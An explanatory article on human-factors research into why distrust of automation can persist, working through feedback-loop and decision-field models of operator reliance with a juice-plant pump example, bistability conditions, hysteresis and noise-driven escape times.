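# Low-trust steady states in human–automation systems: when distrust persists and how models predict it

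## What is a low-trust steady state, and how can distrust sustain itself?

A low-trust steady state is a condition in which a person distrusts an automated system and nothing in their ordinary work changes that. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, are interested in such states because people often learn how good automation is only by using it. For example, an operator in a juice plant runs a pump with an automatic controller. The controller develops a fault and the flow becomes unsteady, so the operator switches the controller off and sets the pump rate by hand. A technician repairs the controller that night, but nobody mentions the repair, and the panel shows only that the controller is off. The operator keeps running the pump by hand for months and learns nothing new about the controller in that time.

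The distrust was justified on the first day but no longer on the second. In much of the early work, volunteers ran a simulated juice pasteurisation plant and could switch its pumps and heater between manual and automatic control. Lee (1992) reported four experiments on a plant of this kind in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*.

### Trust, reliance and capability

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an automated system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Both conditions are necessary. For example, an operator with nothing to lose if a pump malfunctions doesn't need to trust its controller.

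Reliance is the act of using the automation or following its advice. Some researchers call this "dependence". They use "reliance" only for doing nothing while an alarm stays silent, and "compliance" for acting when it sounds. The broad sense is enough for the pump operator example, because the operator chooses only between automatic and manual control.

Capability is how well the automation, or the person working alone, actually performs the task. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) use one number for the automation's capability and another for the operator's, and acknowledge that a single number is a crude summary of a complex system. Self-confidence is the person's belief in their own ability to do the task without the automation, and it can also be wrong. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people had more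 confidence in themselves than in an automated aid, although the aid copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

Disuse is failing to rely on automation when relying on it would give better results, so it depends on how well the operator performs as well as the automation. If the repaired controller holds the flow within limits 95% of the time, leaving it off is disuse when the operator manages 90%, but good judgement when the operator manages 98%.

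Trust and reliance are only weakly correlated on average, though researchers have often treated one as a stand-in for the other. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between people's self-reported trust and how much they used or obeyed the automation. The weighted average was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in use. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six participants. Patton and Wickens (2024), in the later journal review *The relationship of trust and dependence*, again found a low correlation. They also found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

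These correlations compare different people, and they show that people who trust automation more do not, on the whole, rely on it much more. Self-sustaining distrust requires only that a given operator relies less on automation after their own trust has fallen, which these correlations don't test. The evidence for that claim looks better. Lee followed operators over time and found that trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias together accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in their use of three automatic controllers. These figures somewhat overstate the role of trust, because the statistical model, as Gao and Lee note, also included the operator's previous use of the controller.

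Recent studies have repeatedly found gaps between how much people trust automation and how much they use it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators manage four simulated cockpit tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither the aviators' general propensity to trust automation nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how long they left it on. The type of task predicted when they handed work over unprompted, and a heavy workload predicted when they accepted a prompt to do so. With 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, but probably not a strong one. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students rated AI systems poorly but relied on them anyway, which one student explained by saying there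 was nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

Those students distrust the system but see its answers all the time, so they are well placed to notice if it improves. Low trust on a questionnaire therefore does not show that a person has stopped learning. Low use does not show distrust either, since an operator may like the controller but be too busy to set it up. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of studies of AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that researchers should measure reliance as behaviour, case by case, and count how often people reject correct advice. A log of the hours the controller was switched on is not enough to establish disuse, because researchers also have to measure how well the controller and the operator would each have done.

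### The loop

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as parts of a closed loop. They start from an older framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour.

The pump operator begins with beliefs about the controller, drawn from training, colleagues' talk and watching the flow. These beliefs shape trust, which on this account is partly a feeling and only partly a calculation. Trust then combines with self-confidence, workload, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the controller to form an intention to use it or leave it off. An intention to use the controller usually leads to reliance on it, though a rush of other work or a mistake in the settings can prevent this. While the controller runs, the operator can watch how it affects the flow, which changes the operator's beliefs and starts the cycle again.

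People tend not to use a system they distrust, and people who do not use a system learn little about what it can do, so their trust has little chance to grow. An operator who switches a controller off, for example, no longer sees how it performs. The same loop can also build trust. An operator who trusts a controller leaves it on and sees it succeed, and may also check it less, so trust can keep rising despite the occasional fault.

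The strength of the argument depends on what a person can observe without relying on the automation. Some automation only gathers information, such as a display that marks possible targets, and a person can see whether its marks are right without acting on them. But a person can see what the pump controller can do only while it is in control. Gao and Lee call such automation mode-dependent.

Two habits of operators work against this loop. In one of Lee's experiments, people monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. Distrust may therefore bring in more evidence as long as operators leave the automation on, and sustain itself only when they switch it off. Lee and See also allow for exploration, in which operators knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how a system behaves. An operator who tries the controller every Monday, whatever they think of it, will discover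 the repair within a week.

The loop can also turn a small difference in initial trust into a large one, which Lee and See illustrate with two operators who differ slightly in their readiness to trust. As a rough numerical example, suppose both operators rate their own skill at 60 out of 100 and use a controller only if they rate it higher. They have the same new controller, which one rates at 62 and the other at 58. The first switches it on, sees it work and soon rates it at 85. The second never switches it on and still rates it at 58, so the gap between their ratings grows from four points to 27.

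Lee and See suggest that the second operator's trust might decline, but they don't explain why. Missing evidence alone would leave trust at 58, so something else would have to lower it, perhaps stories of old breakdowns. Lee and See also think the loop may explain why people differ so widely in their trust in automation, and why operators drift towards fully automatic or fully manual control. Both patterns fit the loop but are weak evidence for it. People may simply arrive with different attitudes, and an operator who uses a controller whenever trust exceeds self-confidence will use it all the time or not at all, even without feedback.

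### What makes a state steady

A rocker light switch illustrates the terms used to describe such states. It rests in two positions, on and off. Each is a steady state because the forces on the switch balance, so it stays put until somebody disturbs it. Each is also stable because the switch springs back after a light press. Between them is a balance point that is also steady in principle, but it is unstable because the slightest touch sends the switch one way or the other. The positions on the "off" side of that point make up the basin of attraction of "off", which means that a switch released from any of them ends up off.

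The switch also shows hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on its history. A firm press turns the light on. The light stays on after the finger lifts, even though the force on the switch is the same as before the press. To turn it off, someone has to push the switch the other way, hard enough to pass the balance point.

In the switch analogy, the switch's position is the pump operator's level of trust, the press is the fault, and lifting the finger is the repair. If trust has two stable levels, a bad enough fault can push it from the high level to below the balance point, after which it settles at the low level. Repairing the fault will not bring it back, and neither will a brief good experience that leaves trust below the balance point. A low-trust trap is a stable low level of trust that exists even though the automation is capable enough to support a high one.

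An operator who gets no new information about a controller has no reason to change their opinion of it, so their distrust can persist without being a trap. One good afternoon with the controller would raise their trust, and it would stay raised. In a trap, that gain would wear off. The verbal argument about unused systems shows at most why trust stops changing. To produce a trap, a model must include something that pulls trust back down. Lee and See saw that the mathematics of systems with more than one stable state might suit trust, and named hysteresis as one thing it could describe, but their own model is a diagram of boxes and arrows, with no equations for working out whether a second stable level exists.

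### Warranted distrust, slow recovery and the trap

Three different conditions can leave an automatic controller switched off and its operator speaking badly of it. Interpreting nearly any other finding about low-trust states, whether from a model or an experiment, depends on telling these conditions apart.

The controller may really be poor. Low trust that matches poor capability is warranted distrust, and the remedy is to improve the controller. (Lee and See would call this operator's trust well calibrated, because they use "distrust" only for trust that falls short of capability.) Warranted distrust can last as long as self-sustaining distrust if the fault is what Lee and See call chronic, a lasting defect such as a software bug, rather than an acute fault that passes or gets repaired. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, argue that users of fallible systems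 need some distrust, because willingness to rely on a system does not help them notice when they should not. No fixed reliability figure separates warranted from unwarranted distrust. The boundary depends on how well the person could do alone, and often on the situation, since a controller that is excellent in steady running may perform badly at start-up.

Trust may also be low because the controller works well again but the operator's trust has not yet recovered. Trust has inertia. In Lee's first experiment, both passing and continuing faults affected trust over several trials. Lee and See report that a simple equation describes this pattern, with trust closing a constant fraction of the remaining gap in each period. If that fraction is *s*, a gap that starts at *G* shrinks to *G*(1 − *s*)ⁿ after *n* trials. Gao and Lee set *s* at one half, which had fitted an earlier experiment on a similar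 task. A shortfall of 40 points then falls to 20, 10 and 5, and to just over one point after five trials. Trust that follows this equation always recovers eventually, provided that the operator already has a correct belief about the controller, but an operator on manual control may have no way to form one.

The third possibility is the trap, where the controller is good but trust stays low indefinitely. In principle, waiting long enough would distinguish the trap from slow recovery, but experiments end after a few hours or days, and trust that is still low by then is consistent with both. Lee and See cite a 1992 experiment with this ambiguity, in which trust did not fully recover after the automation improved. Their description of hysteresis as a delayed response that depends on the direction of change does not resolve the ambiguity, because it also covers trust that falls quickly and returns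 slowly without a second stable level.

Waiting can't distinguish a trap from warranted distrust, because both persist. Telling them apart requires either measuring the controller's performance directly against the operator's, or making the operator use the controller long enough to see how it performs now. After that use, the operator will tend to trust a good controller, while a bad one's performance will confirm the operator's distrust. The same person can also move from one condition to another without noticing. For example, the pump operator's distrust stopped being warranted on the night of the repair, but nothing in the control room looked different the next morning.

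## When does a simple feedback model have two stable levels of trust?

The smallest model that can answer this question has one user, one automated system and one number for trust. Let *T* be trust on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *q* be the automation's capability on the same scale, for instance the share of occasions on which it does the job properly. Suppose for now that the user sees how the automation performs on every occasion, whether or not they rely on it. Air traffic controllers are roughly in this position with radar, as Gao and Lee point out, because they can watch how it works even when they don't accept its information. On each occasion trust moves a fixed fraction *s* of the way towards capability:

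*T*ₙ₊₁ = *T*ₙ + *s*(*q* − *T*ₙ)

Trust stops changing only when *T* = *q*, so the model has one steady state, and trust returns to it after any disturbance. With *s* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.9, a user who starts at 0.2 reaches 0.81 after 20 occasions and keeps climbing towards 0.9. A very bad first impression delays this rise but can't prevent it. Low trust lasts only if *q* is low, in which case it is warranted, so the model needs another mechanism to produce lasting unwarranted distrust.

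### Letting observation depend on use

Gao and Lee's example of the opposite situation is the automatic sorter on a photocopier, which nobody can judge without using it. To represent this, let *u*(*T*) be the probability that the user relies on the automation on a given occasion, which increases with trust. When the user relies on the automation, trust moves towards *q* as before. When the user works by hand, trust drifts at the same rate towards a prior impression *m*, which is what the user would think of the automation without any experience of it.

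The drift lowers trust during manual work, an effect left out of the verbal argument about unused systems. If trust stayed constant during manual work, its average change per occasion would be *s* × *u*(*T*) × (*q* − *T*), which is zero only at *T* = *q* unless use stops altogether. A distrustful user would therefore still learn, though very slowly.

Gao and Lee's own model contains a drift of this sort. An operator's belief about the automation moves towards the truth when information is available and back towards the operator's initial belief when it isn't. That people behave this way is an assumption. It seems reasonable for someone whose memory of a few good runs fades while the machine's reputation stays the same, but much less so for someone who has had ten good years on the controller and one week on manual.

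The steady states follow from the average change in trust on one occasion, which is

*s*[*u*(*T*)(*q* − *T*) + (1 − *u*(*T*))(*m* − *T*)] = *s*[*m* + (*q* − *m*)*u*(*T*) − *T*].

Setting this to zero gives the steady-state condition:

*T* = *m* + (*q* − *m*)*u*(*T*)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the prior impression and the true capability, and the weight on true capability is how often the user looks. The learning rate *s* has dropped out. It affects how fast trust changes, but not the level of trust at which the average change is zero.

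### A worked example

The number of solutions depends on the shape of *u*. A common choice is the logistic curve, an S-shaped function that rises from near 0 to near 1:

*u*(*T*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*T* − *c*)))

Here *c* is the midpoint, the level of trust at which the user relies on the automation half the time, and *k* sets how steeply use rises with trust around that point. For the pump operator, *c* roughly corresponds to self-confidence.

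This example uses the invented values *m* = 0.2, *q* = 0.9, *k* = 12 and *c* = 0.55. They describe a good controller with a poor reputation, and an operator who uses it on 10% of occasions when trust is 0.37 and on 90% when trust is 0.73.

At *T* = 0.55 the operator uses the controller half the time, so the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55 and the condition holds. It also holds near 0.21 and 0.89. At 0.21 the operator uses the controller about one time in 59, too seldom to offset the drift towards 0.2. At 0.89 the operator uses it all but one time in 59.

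The direction in which trust moves between these steady states determines which are stable. At *T* = 0.4 the operator uses the controller on 14% of occasions and the right-hand side is 0.30, so trust falls. At *T* = 0.7 use is 86% and the right-hand side is 0.80, so trust rises. Trust therefore moves away from 0.55, towards 0.21 if it starts below and towards 0.89 if it starts above. The states at 0.21 and 0.89 are stable, and the basin of attraction of the low state is everything below 0.55.

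The state at 0.21 is a low-trust trap because the same controller supports trust of 0.89 in an operator with a different history. An operator can fall into this trap even without a fault. For example, a new operator who has heard only bad things about the controller starts at 0.2, which is inside the basin, and stays there.

### The slope condition

On a graph of the steady-state condition, the left-hand side is a diagonal line and the right-hand side is an S-shaped curve. Steady states are the points where they cross. The curve starts above the diagonal at *T* = *m*, because the user relies on the automation at least occasionally, and ends below it at *T* = *q*, so the two must cross at least once. For there to be two stable states, the curve must also cross back above the diagonal between them, with a slope greater than the diagonal's slope of 1 at that crossing.

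The logistic curve has slope *ku*(1 − *u*), which is greatest at the midpoint, where *u* = ½ and the slope is *k*/4. Multiplying by (*q* − *m*) gives the greatest slope of the right-hand side. Two stable states therefore require

(*q* − *m*)*k*/4 > 1.

In the example this quantity is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. If the same controller had a decent reputation, *m* = 0.6, the quantity would drop to 0.9 and the low state would be impossible, whatever the operator's midpoint. A small gap between reputation and capability can sustain a low state only if use responds very sharply to trust.

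The smaller the gap, the more sharply use must rise with trust. With a gap of 0.7, *k* must exceed 5.7, which means that use can rise from 10% to 90% over as much as three-quarters of the trust scale. With a gap of 0.3, the same rise has to fit into a third of the scale. The weak correlation between trust and use that Patton found is poor evidence that real values of *k* are low, because operators who each switch abruptly, but at different levels of trust, would also produce a weak correlation.

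The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the steep part of the curve must also lie in the right place. If only the midpoint *c* changes in the example, the greatest slope stays at 2.1, but two stable states exist only while *c* is between about 0.45 and 0.65. An operator with a midpoint of 0.40 tries the controller often enough, even when trust is lowest, to discover that it works well, so only the high state remains. An operator with a midpoint of 0.70 has only the low state and ends up near 0.20 from any starting point, even though the controller still works nine times out of ten.

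Economists arrived at the same algebra while studying how people copy each other. In a survey of research on social interactions, Blume, Brock and colleagues describe a group whose members each choose between two options and gain from matching the majority. The group has one equilibrium if the pull of the majority is weak. It has three if the pull is strong and neither option has too large an advantage apart from its popularity. They explain that if one option is clearly attractive for private reasons, enough people choose it anyway that the majority can't settle on the other. The same reasoning applies to the operator, for whom a very low or very high midpoint leaves only one equilibrium.

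*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) derives a corresponding condition for people who stop checking AI answers because they see others not checking. The strength of the social pull times the decisiveness of choice must exceed 4, which corresponds to *k*(*q* − *m*) > 4 here, and the net advantage of being careful must fall within a limited interval. The match confirms that the arithmetic is standard, but it does not support the idea that distrust works this way, because the mechanism is quite different.

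### Hysteresis

In the next case, the controller deteriorates and then recovers. The table gives the example's steady states for several values of *q*, with *m*, *k* and *c* unchanged.

| Capability *q* | Low stable state | Unstable state | High stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.21 | none | none |
| 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

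An operator whose trust starts at 0.89 loses it gradually as *q* falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The high and unstable states approach each other, meet when *q* is about 0.78 and trust is about 0.68, and disappear. Below that value of *q*, only the low state remains, and trust falls to it. A drop in capability from 0.79 to 0.77 therefore reduces trust far more than the earlier drop from 0.90 to 0.80.

Restoring the controller doesn't reverse this. When *q* returns to 0.90 the high state exists again, but trust is at 0.21, deep in the other basin. Even a perfect controller, with *q* = 1, raises the low state only from 0.212 to 0.214. The formula would require *q* to exceed 2.3 before the low state vanished, and no capability can exceed 1. An operator who almost never looks gains almost nothing from the improvement. (Making the operator use the controller on a fixed share of occasions is another matter,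 since that changes *u* itself.)

Whether a temporary fault lowers trust permanently depends on how long the fault lasts. Suppose *s* = 0.1 and a fault cuts *q* from 0.9 to 0.5. If trust changes by the average amount on each occasion, it falls from 0.89 to 0.57 after 12 occasions and to 0.546, just below the unstable state, after 13. If a technician repairs the controller after the 12th occasion, trust climbs back to 0.89, but if the repair comes one occasion later, trust continues to fall to 0.21.

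The table also contains a case where distrust is unwarranted but is not a trap. Suppose the operator's midpoint reflects real skill, so that the operator alone would succeed on 55% of occasions. A controller with *q* = 0.75 is clearly better, so leaving it off is disuse. Yet the model has no high-trust state at *q* = 0.75, because drift on days without the controller lowers trust faster than experience with a moderately good controller can raise it. High trust can sustain itself only when the controller is much more capable than the operator.

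### Unequal learning rates

The example assumes that an occasion with the automation moves trust at the same rate as an occasion without it. There is no good reason to expect this, and Gao and Lee's model gives the two rates separate symbols, *b*₁ for learning while information is available and *b*₀ for the slide back when it isn't. With separate rates the steady-state condition keeps its form but *u*(*T*) gives way to a weight

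*w*(*T*) = *b*₁*u*(*T*) / [*b*₁*u*(*T*) + *b*₀(1 − *u*(*T*))].

For a logistic *u*, this weight is also logistic, with the same steepness *k* and a midpoint of *c* − ln(*b*₁/*b*₀)/*k*. Unequal rates therefore shift the midpoint without changing the slope condition. If operators learn faster from use than they forget without it, the steady states change as they would if operators were more willing to use the automation.

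In the example, the low state that forms the trap disappears once learning from use is more than about 3.3 times as fast as the drift, because the effective midpoint then falls below 0.45. If the drift is instead more than 3.3 times as fast as learning, the high state disappears. An operator probably learns more from watching a controller run for an hour than they lose in an hour without it, so the equal-rates example probably overstates how common traps are for an operator with this midpoint. A more self-confident operator can be trapped even when learning is ten times as fast as the drift, because two stable states then exist for midpoints between about 0.64 and 0.84.

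If *b*₀ is exactly zero, there is no trap at any midpoint. This leaves only the slow learner described above, whose trust does not change between rare encounters with the automation.

### When failures weigh more than successes

So far trust has moved towards *q* itself, as though the user could read capability off a dial. More realistically, the user sees a success or a failure. Let a success move trust a fraction *s*₊ of the way to 1 and a failure move it a fraction *s*₋ of the way to 0. If the two fractions are equal, trust under constant use still settles, on average, at *q*. If failures count λ times as much as successes, it settles at

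*q*ₑ = *q* / [*q* + λ(1 − *q*)].

*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result behind this formula. When a person updates an estimate at different rates after good and bad surprises, the estimate converges to an expectile rather than to the average outcome. An expectile is a kind of average that gives extra weight to outcomes on one side of it.

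A controller that succeeds on 90% of occasions therefore earns long-run trust of 0.82 if failures count double and 0.75 if they count triple. In the example, the high-trust state remains at about 0.79 with double weight but disappears with triple weight. (Heavier failures also speed up learning a little, which lowers the capability needed for a high state from 0.78 to 0.76, but 0.75 is still too low.) With triple weight, the operator ends up distrusting a controller that works nine times out of ten, whatever their initial trust. A strong enough asymmetry thus produces lasting distrust without two stable states, because even someone who uses good automation all the time comes to see it as mediocre.

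There is decent evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) draws this conclusion from several earlier experiments, including one in which trust declined sharply after one or two failures. Lee and See likewise report that an automated system's worst behaviour tends to shape people's trust in it. But the asymmetry does not hold for everyone. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) studied 51 people supervising an autonomous robot. The fitted models showed a "pessimistic" pattern for 32.6% of participants and an "optimistic" one for 8.2%, while most responded about equally to good and bad performance. No single value of λ therefore fits everyone, and even equal weights would misdescribe about four in ten of these participants.

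### Noise

All of these calculations follow the average change in trust. A real operator either uses the controller on a given day or doesn't, so trust moves in jumps, and a run of lucky days can carry it out of a state that is stable on average.

The size of the jumps in trust, set by *s*, greatly affects how long distrust lasts. If *s* = 0.5, a single use lifts trust from 0.21 to just under 0.56, already past the unstable state. At the low state, the operator uses the controller about once in 59 occasions, and after that one use has roughly an even chance of going on to the high state, so distrust lasts for roughly a hundred occasions. If *s* = 0.1, it takes seven uses in a row to get past 0.55, and the chance of that from the low state is about one in four million. The operator can also get there with a few manual days in between, which makes escape more likely but still very rare. The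 steady states are the same in both cases because *s* doesn't appear in the condition that defines them.

Physicists have studied the same problem for particles that random knocks can push out of a dip in an energy landscape. Under *Kramers' law*, which *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) derives, the average escape time is proportional to exp(Δ*V*/*D*) when the noise is weak, where Δ*V* is the height of the barrier around the dip and *D* is the strength of the noise. A barrier five times the noise strength multiplies the escape time by about 150, and one ten times the noise strength multiplies it by about 22,000. When the barrier is no higher than the noise strength, according to *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), the particle leaves before it has settled and there is no single escape rate, so a state that is stable in the equations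 may not persist in practice.

For trust, the barrier is the area between the curve and the diagonal from a stable state to the unstable one. Kramers' law is only approximate here because the jumps are larger at some levels of trust than at others. At *q* = 0.90 the barriers around the low and high states are equal. At *q* = 0.80 the high state still exists, but its barrier is only about a sixteenth of its height at *q* = 0.90, so a few unlucky days could move trust to the low state well before capability falls to 0.78. Raising *q* from 0.90 to 1.00 leaves the low state where it was but lowers its barrier by about a fifth. If that barrier started at ten times the noise, the average wait for an escape would become about nine times shorter. Improving the automation therefore helps an operator leave the low state sooner in the noisy model, although it appears to have no effect in the average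 one.

Noise also makes some states more likely than others in the long run. Blume and colleagues report that a population in a dynamic version of their model spends most of its time near the equilibrium with the highest average payoff. This is of little benefit to workers if reaching that equilibrium takes longer than a working life.

Averaging over many people reduces noise, so groups can stay at one level of trust for longer than individuals. In *Sudden Trust Collapse in Networked Societies* (2014), da Gama Batista, Bouchaud and Challet simulated a network whose members form and cut ties according to how trustworthy they seem. With up to about 100 members, the network jumped between high and low confidence without an outside cause. In larger networks, such jumps became exponentially rare, and the starting point determined the outcome.

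Differences between people can also remove or hide the two stable levels. Biswas simulated 400 varied agents with settings that met the slope condition, and found no hysteresis. Runs that started with low trust ended in the same place as runs that started with high trust, even when Biswas made the agents' choices much more decisive. Biswas attributes this to differences between agents, to chance and to the way conditions drift as agents learn. Those agents influence one another, so variety among them weakens the one loop they all share, but in the pump example each operator has a separate loop. A hundred operators with different midpoints could each switch abruptly between two stable levels of trust while their average trust rose and fell smoothly, and an experimenter who plotted only the average would not see the switches.

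## What does the main model of operator reliance predict?

Gao and Lee model the operator's decision itself, which the simple model replaces with a smooth curve. Their operator either leaves a controller on automatic or runs the process by hand, and sticks with that choice until something prompts a switch. They started from decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993 to explain how people deliberate between risky options.

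In that theory, a person's attention jumps between the things that might go wrong, and a preference builds up until it crosses a threshold and the person chooses. Gao and Lee illustrate this with invented payoffs. An operator on automatic control loses 500 points if the automation is faulty and gains 500 if the manual controls are faulty. An operator on manual control gains 200 points if the automation is faulty and loses 200 if the manual controls are faulty. If *w* is the share of attention an operator gives to the automation fault, automatic control is better by 700(1 − 2*w*) points on average, so preference drifts towards it when *w* is below one half.

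Decision field theory describes a single choice, but a plant operator makes the same choice repeatedly, and each choice affects what they see before the next one. Gao and Lee therefore developed extended decision field theory, which drops the payoffs and makes preference depend on beliefs that the operator updates with experience.

### From belief to reliance

The model has two capabilities, *C*ₐ for the automation (the *q* of the simple model) and *C*ₘ for the operator on manual control. The operator knows neither, but has a belief about each, *B*ₐ and *B*ₘ. While the operator can observe the automation, the belief about it moves a fraction *b*₁ of the way towards the truth at every update:

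*B*ₐ(*n*) = *B*ₐ(*n* − 1) + *b*₁[*C*ₐ(*n* − 1) − *B*ₐ(*n* − 1)]

While the operator can't observe it, the belief slides back towards its starting value:

*B*ₐ(*n*) = *B*ₐ(*n* − 1) + *b*₀[*B*ₐ(0) − *B*ₐ(*n* − 1)]

The belief about manual control follows the same two rules, with *C*ₘ and *B*ₘ(0) in place of *C*ₐ and *B*ₐ(0). Gao and Lee report the reciprocals of the two rates, so their value of 50 for the slide back means *b*₀ = 0.02 here. The learning rate *b*₁ represents how clearly the interface shows what the plant is doing.

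Trust *T* and self-confidence *SC* follow the beliefs with a lag:

*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*)*T*(*n* − 1) + *sB*ₐ(*n*) + *ε*

*SC*(*n*) = (1 − *s*)*SC*(*n* − 1) + *sB*ₘ(*n*) + *ε*

Each *ε* is a random disturbance with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. It covers everything else that sways an operator from moment to moment, such as wandering attention. Preference for automatic control is the difference between the two attitudes:

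*P*(*n*) = *T*(*n*) − *SC*(*n*)

An operator on manual control switches to automatic when *P* rises above a threshold θ, and an operator on automatic control switches to manual when *P* falls below −θ. Between −θ and θ, operators stay in their current mode. Gao and Lee chose θ = 0.27, so an operator on manual control whose self-confidence is 0.6 will stay on manual until trust rises above 0.87.

The threshold is also the main way risk can enter the model. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, point out that the model has no explicit variable for risk and say that the payoffs account for it. But the extended version replaces those payoffs with the difference between two capabilities. Gao and Lee do remark that important, complex or risky decisions call for a higher θ, so higher stakes would make operators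 slower to switch in either direction.

### Where the type of automation enters

The model covers two types of automation, which differ only in the rule for updating belief. With mode-independent automation, the operator can observe the automation's capability whether or not it is in use, so *B*ₐ always moves towards the truth. If the automation is mode-dependent, the operator can observe its capability only while it is in use, so *B*ₐ moves towards the truth during automatic control and back towards its initial value, *B*ₐ(0), during manual control.

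Gao and Lee apply the same distinction to manual control. Operators can often judge their own skill only by controlling the system manually. When that is the case, their self-confidence gradually returns towards its starting value during long periods of automatic control.

Whether a system is mode-dependent or mode-independent depends on how the work is arranged as well as on the machine. A pump controller is mode-dependent in a plant where an operator can leave it off for months. If every shift had to begin with the controller on, the operator would see it work every day, and the mode-independent rule would better describe the operator's beliefs.

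### Two modes that sustain themselves

Gao and Lee explored their model by simulation, but with the noise switched off the equations are simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose that both automatic and manual control are mode-dependent. After a long period of manual control, the operator's belief about their own skill has reached *C*ₘ and their belief about the automation has slid back to *B*ₐ(0). Trust and self-confidence have caught up with these beliefs, so preference has settled at the difference between them. The operator stays on manual control indefinitely if

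*B*ₐ(0) − *C*ₘ < θ.

After a long period of automatic control, the operator has an accurate belief about the automation and has gone back to their initial belief about themselves. They stay on automatic control indefinitely if

*C*ₐ − *B*ₘ(0) > −θ.

When both conditions hold, each mode sustains itself, and which one the operator stays in depends on their history. For example, suppose θ = 0.27, automation capability is 0.9, manual capability is 0.6, and the operator's initial beliefs are 0.5 in the automation and 0.6 in their own skill. During manual control, preference settles at 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, below the 0.27 needed to switch to automatic. During automatic control, it settles at 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, above the −0.27 at which the operator would switch to manual. An operator who is on automatic therefore stays there with trust of 0.9, while one who switched to manual because of a fault stays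 there with trust of 0.5, even after the fault is repaired.

If the same automation is mode-independent, the operator can watch it recover while on manual control. Preference then rises toward 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which is just above the threshold, and the operator returns to automatic. With a perfectly clear interface, an operator whose preference is −0.3 when the repair takes effect switches back after only five updates.

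The state at 0.5 meets the definition of a low-trust trap. The automation could support trust of 0.9, but if a colleague's praise for it raises the operator's trust, that trust falls back to 0.5 unless it first passes 0.87. *C*ₐ doesn't appear in the condition for manual control, so replacing the controller with a perfect one wouldn't get the operator to use the automation again. The operator would try it again if their own performance declined enough for *C*ₘ to fall below 0.23, because their self-confidence would fall too.

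In the model, the operator's belief drifts back to its initial value, so trust rises again after a bad fault. If belief starts at 0.5 and a fault lowers it to 0.2, it returns to 0.5 and stays there, even if the operator never sees the controller again.

The simple model had no trap without drift. In the noise-free version of the main model, an operator on manual control never samples the automation, so manual control can persist even when *b*₀ is zero. Belief then stays where the fault left it instead of returning to a particular level, and any level too low to prompt a switch keeps the operator on manual control.

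However, an operator can persist with manual control without distrusting the automation. The condition holds for any initial belief below 0.87. An operator with an initial belief of 0.8 thinks the automation is clearly better than their own 0.6, but the difference is too small to make them switch. Mode-independent automation produces this state too. If its capability were 0.8 and the operator knew it, they would still stay on manual.

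An operator with complete information about both modes never stays in one that is worse than the other by more than θ, so the resulting loss is limited. With mode-dependent automation there is no such limit, because nothing the automation does can affect an operator who isn't using it.

In the example, an operator using automatic control switches to manual control only when the automation's capability drops below 0.33, although manual control is the better choice below 0.6. The operator switches back when capability exceeds 0.87 if the automation is mode-independent, but never switches back if it is mode-dependent.

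A clear interface gets the operator out of automatic control sooner, which is usually good. Suppose a fault lowers the automation's capability from 0.9 to 0.2. The operator switches to manual after about five updates with a clear interface (*b*₁ = 0.5) and after 18 with an unclear one (*b*₁ = 0.1). If a technician repairs the fault after ten updates, the operator with the unclear interface is still on automatic and sees the recovery. The operator with the clear interface made the better decision by switching during the fault, but can stay on manual permanently as a result.

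### How long until a chance return?

This permanence holds only without noise. In the worked example, preference during manual control fluctuates around −0.1, and a run of favourable disturbances will eventually raise it above 0.27.

Gao and Lee print a variance of 0.1 for each disturbance, but their threshold of 0.27, derived as 1.9 times √(2σ²), implies a standard deviation of 0.1. With that standard deviation, the disturbance to preference has a standard deviation of 0.14 on each update. When *s* = 0.5, half of the previous deviation carries over, which raises the overall standard deviation of preference to 0.16. The threshold is then about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, so the chance of crossing it is roughly 1% per update and the average wait is about 100 updates.

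An operator who has just been through the fault that cut capability to 0.2 waits nearly 200 updates before returning to automatic, because belief climbs back to 0.5 slowly. After the return, a clear interface soon corrects the operator's belief. Preference then fluctuates around 0.3, and the operator accidentally switches to manual again after about 4,300 updates on average. Over a very long period, this operator would spend about 98% of the time on automatic.

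The wait depends heavily on the operator's initial belief about the automation. It is about 27 updates if that belief is 0.6, 540 if it is 0.4 and 4,300 if it is 0.3. In the last case, the operator would use manual control for about half of a very long period, even though the automation performs much better than they do.

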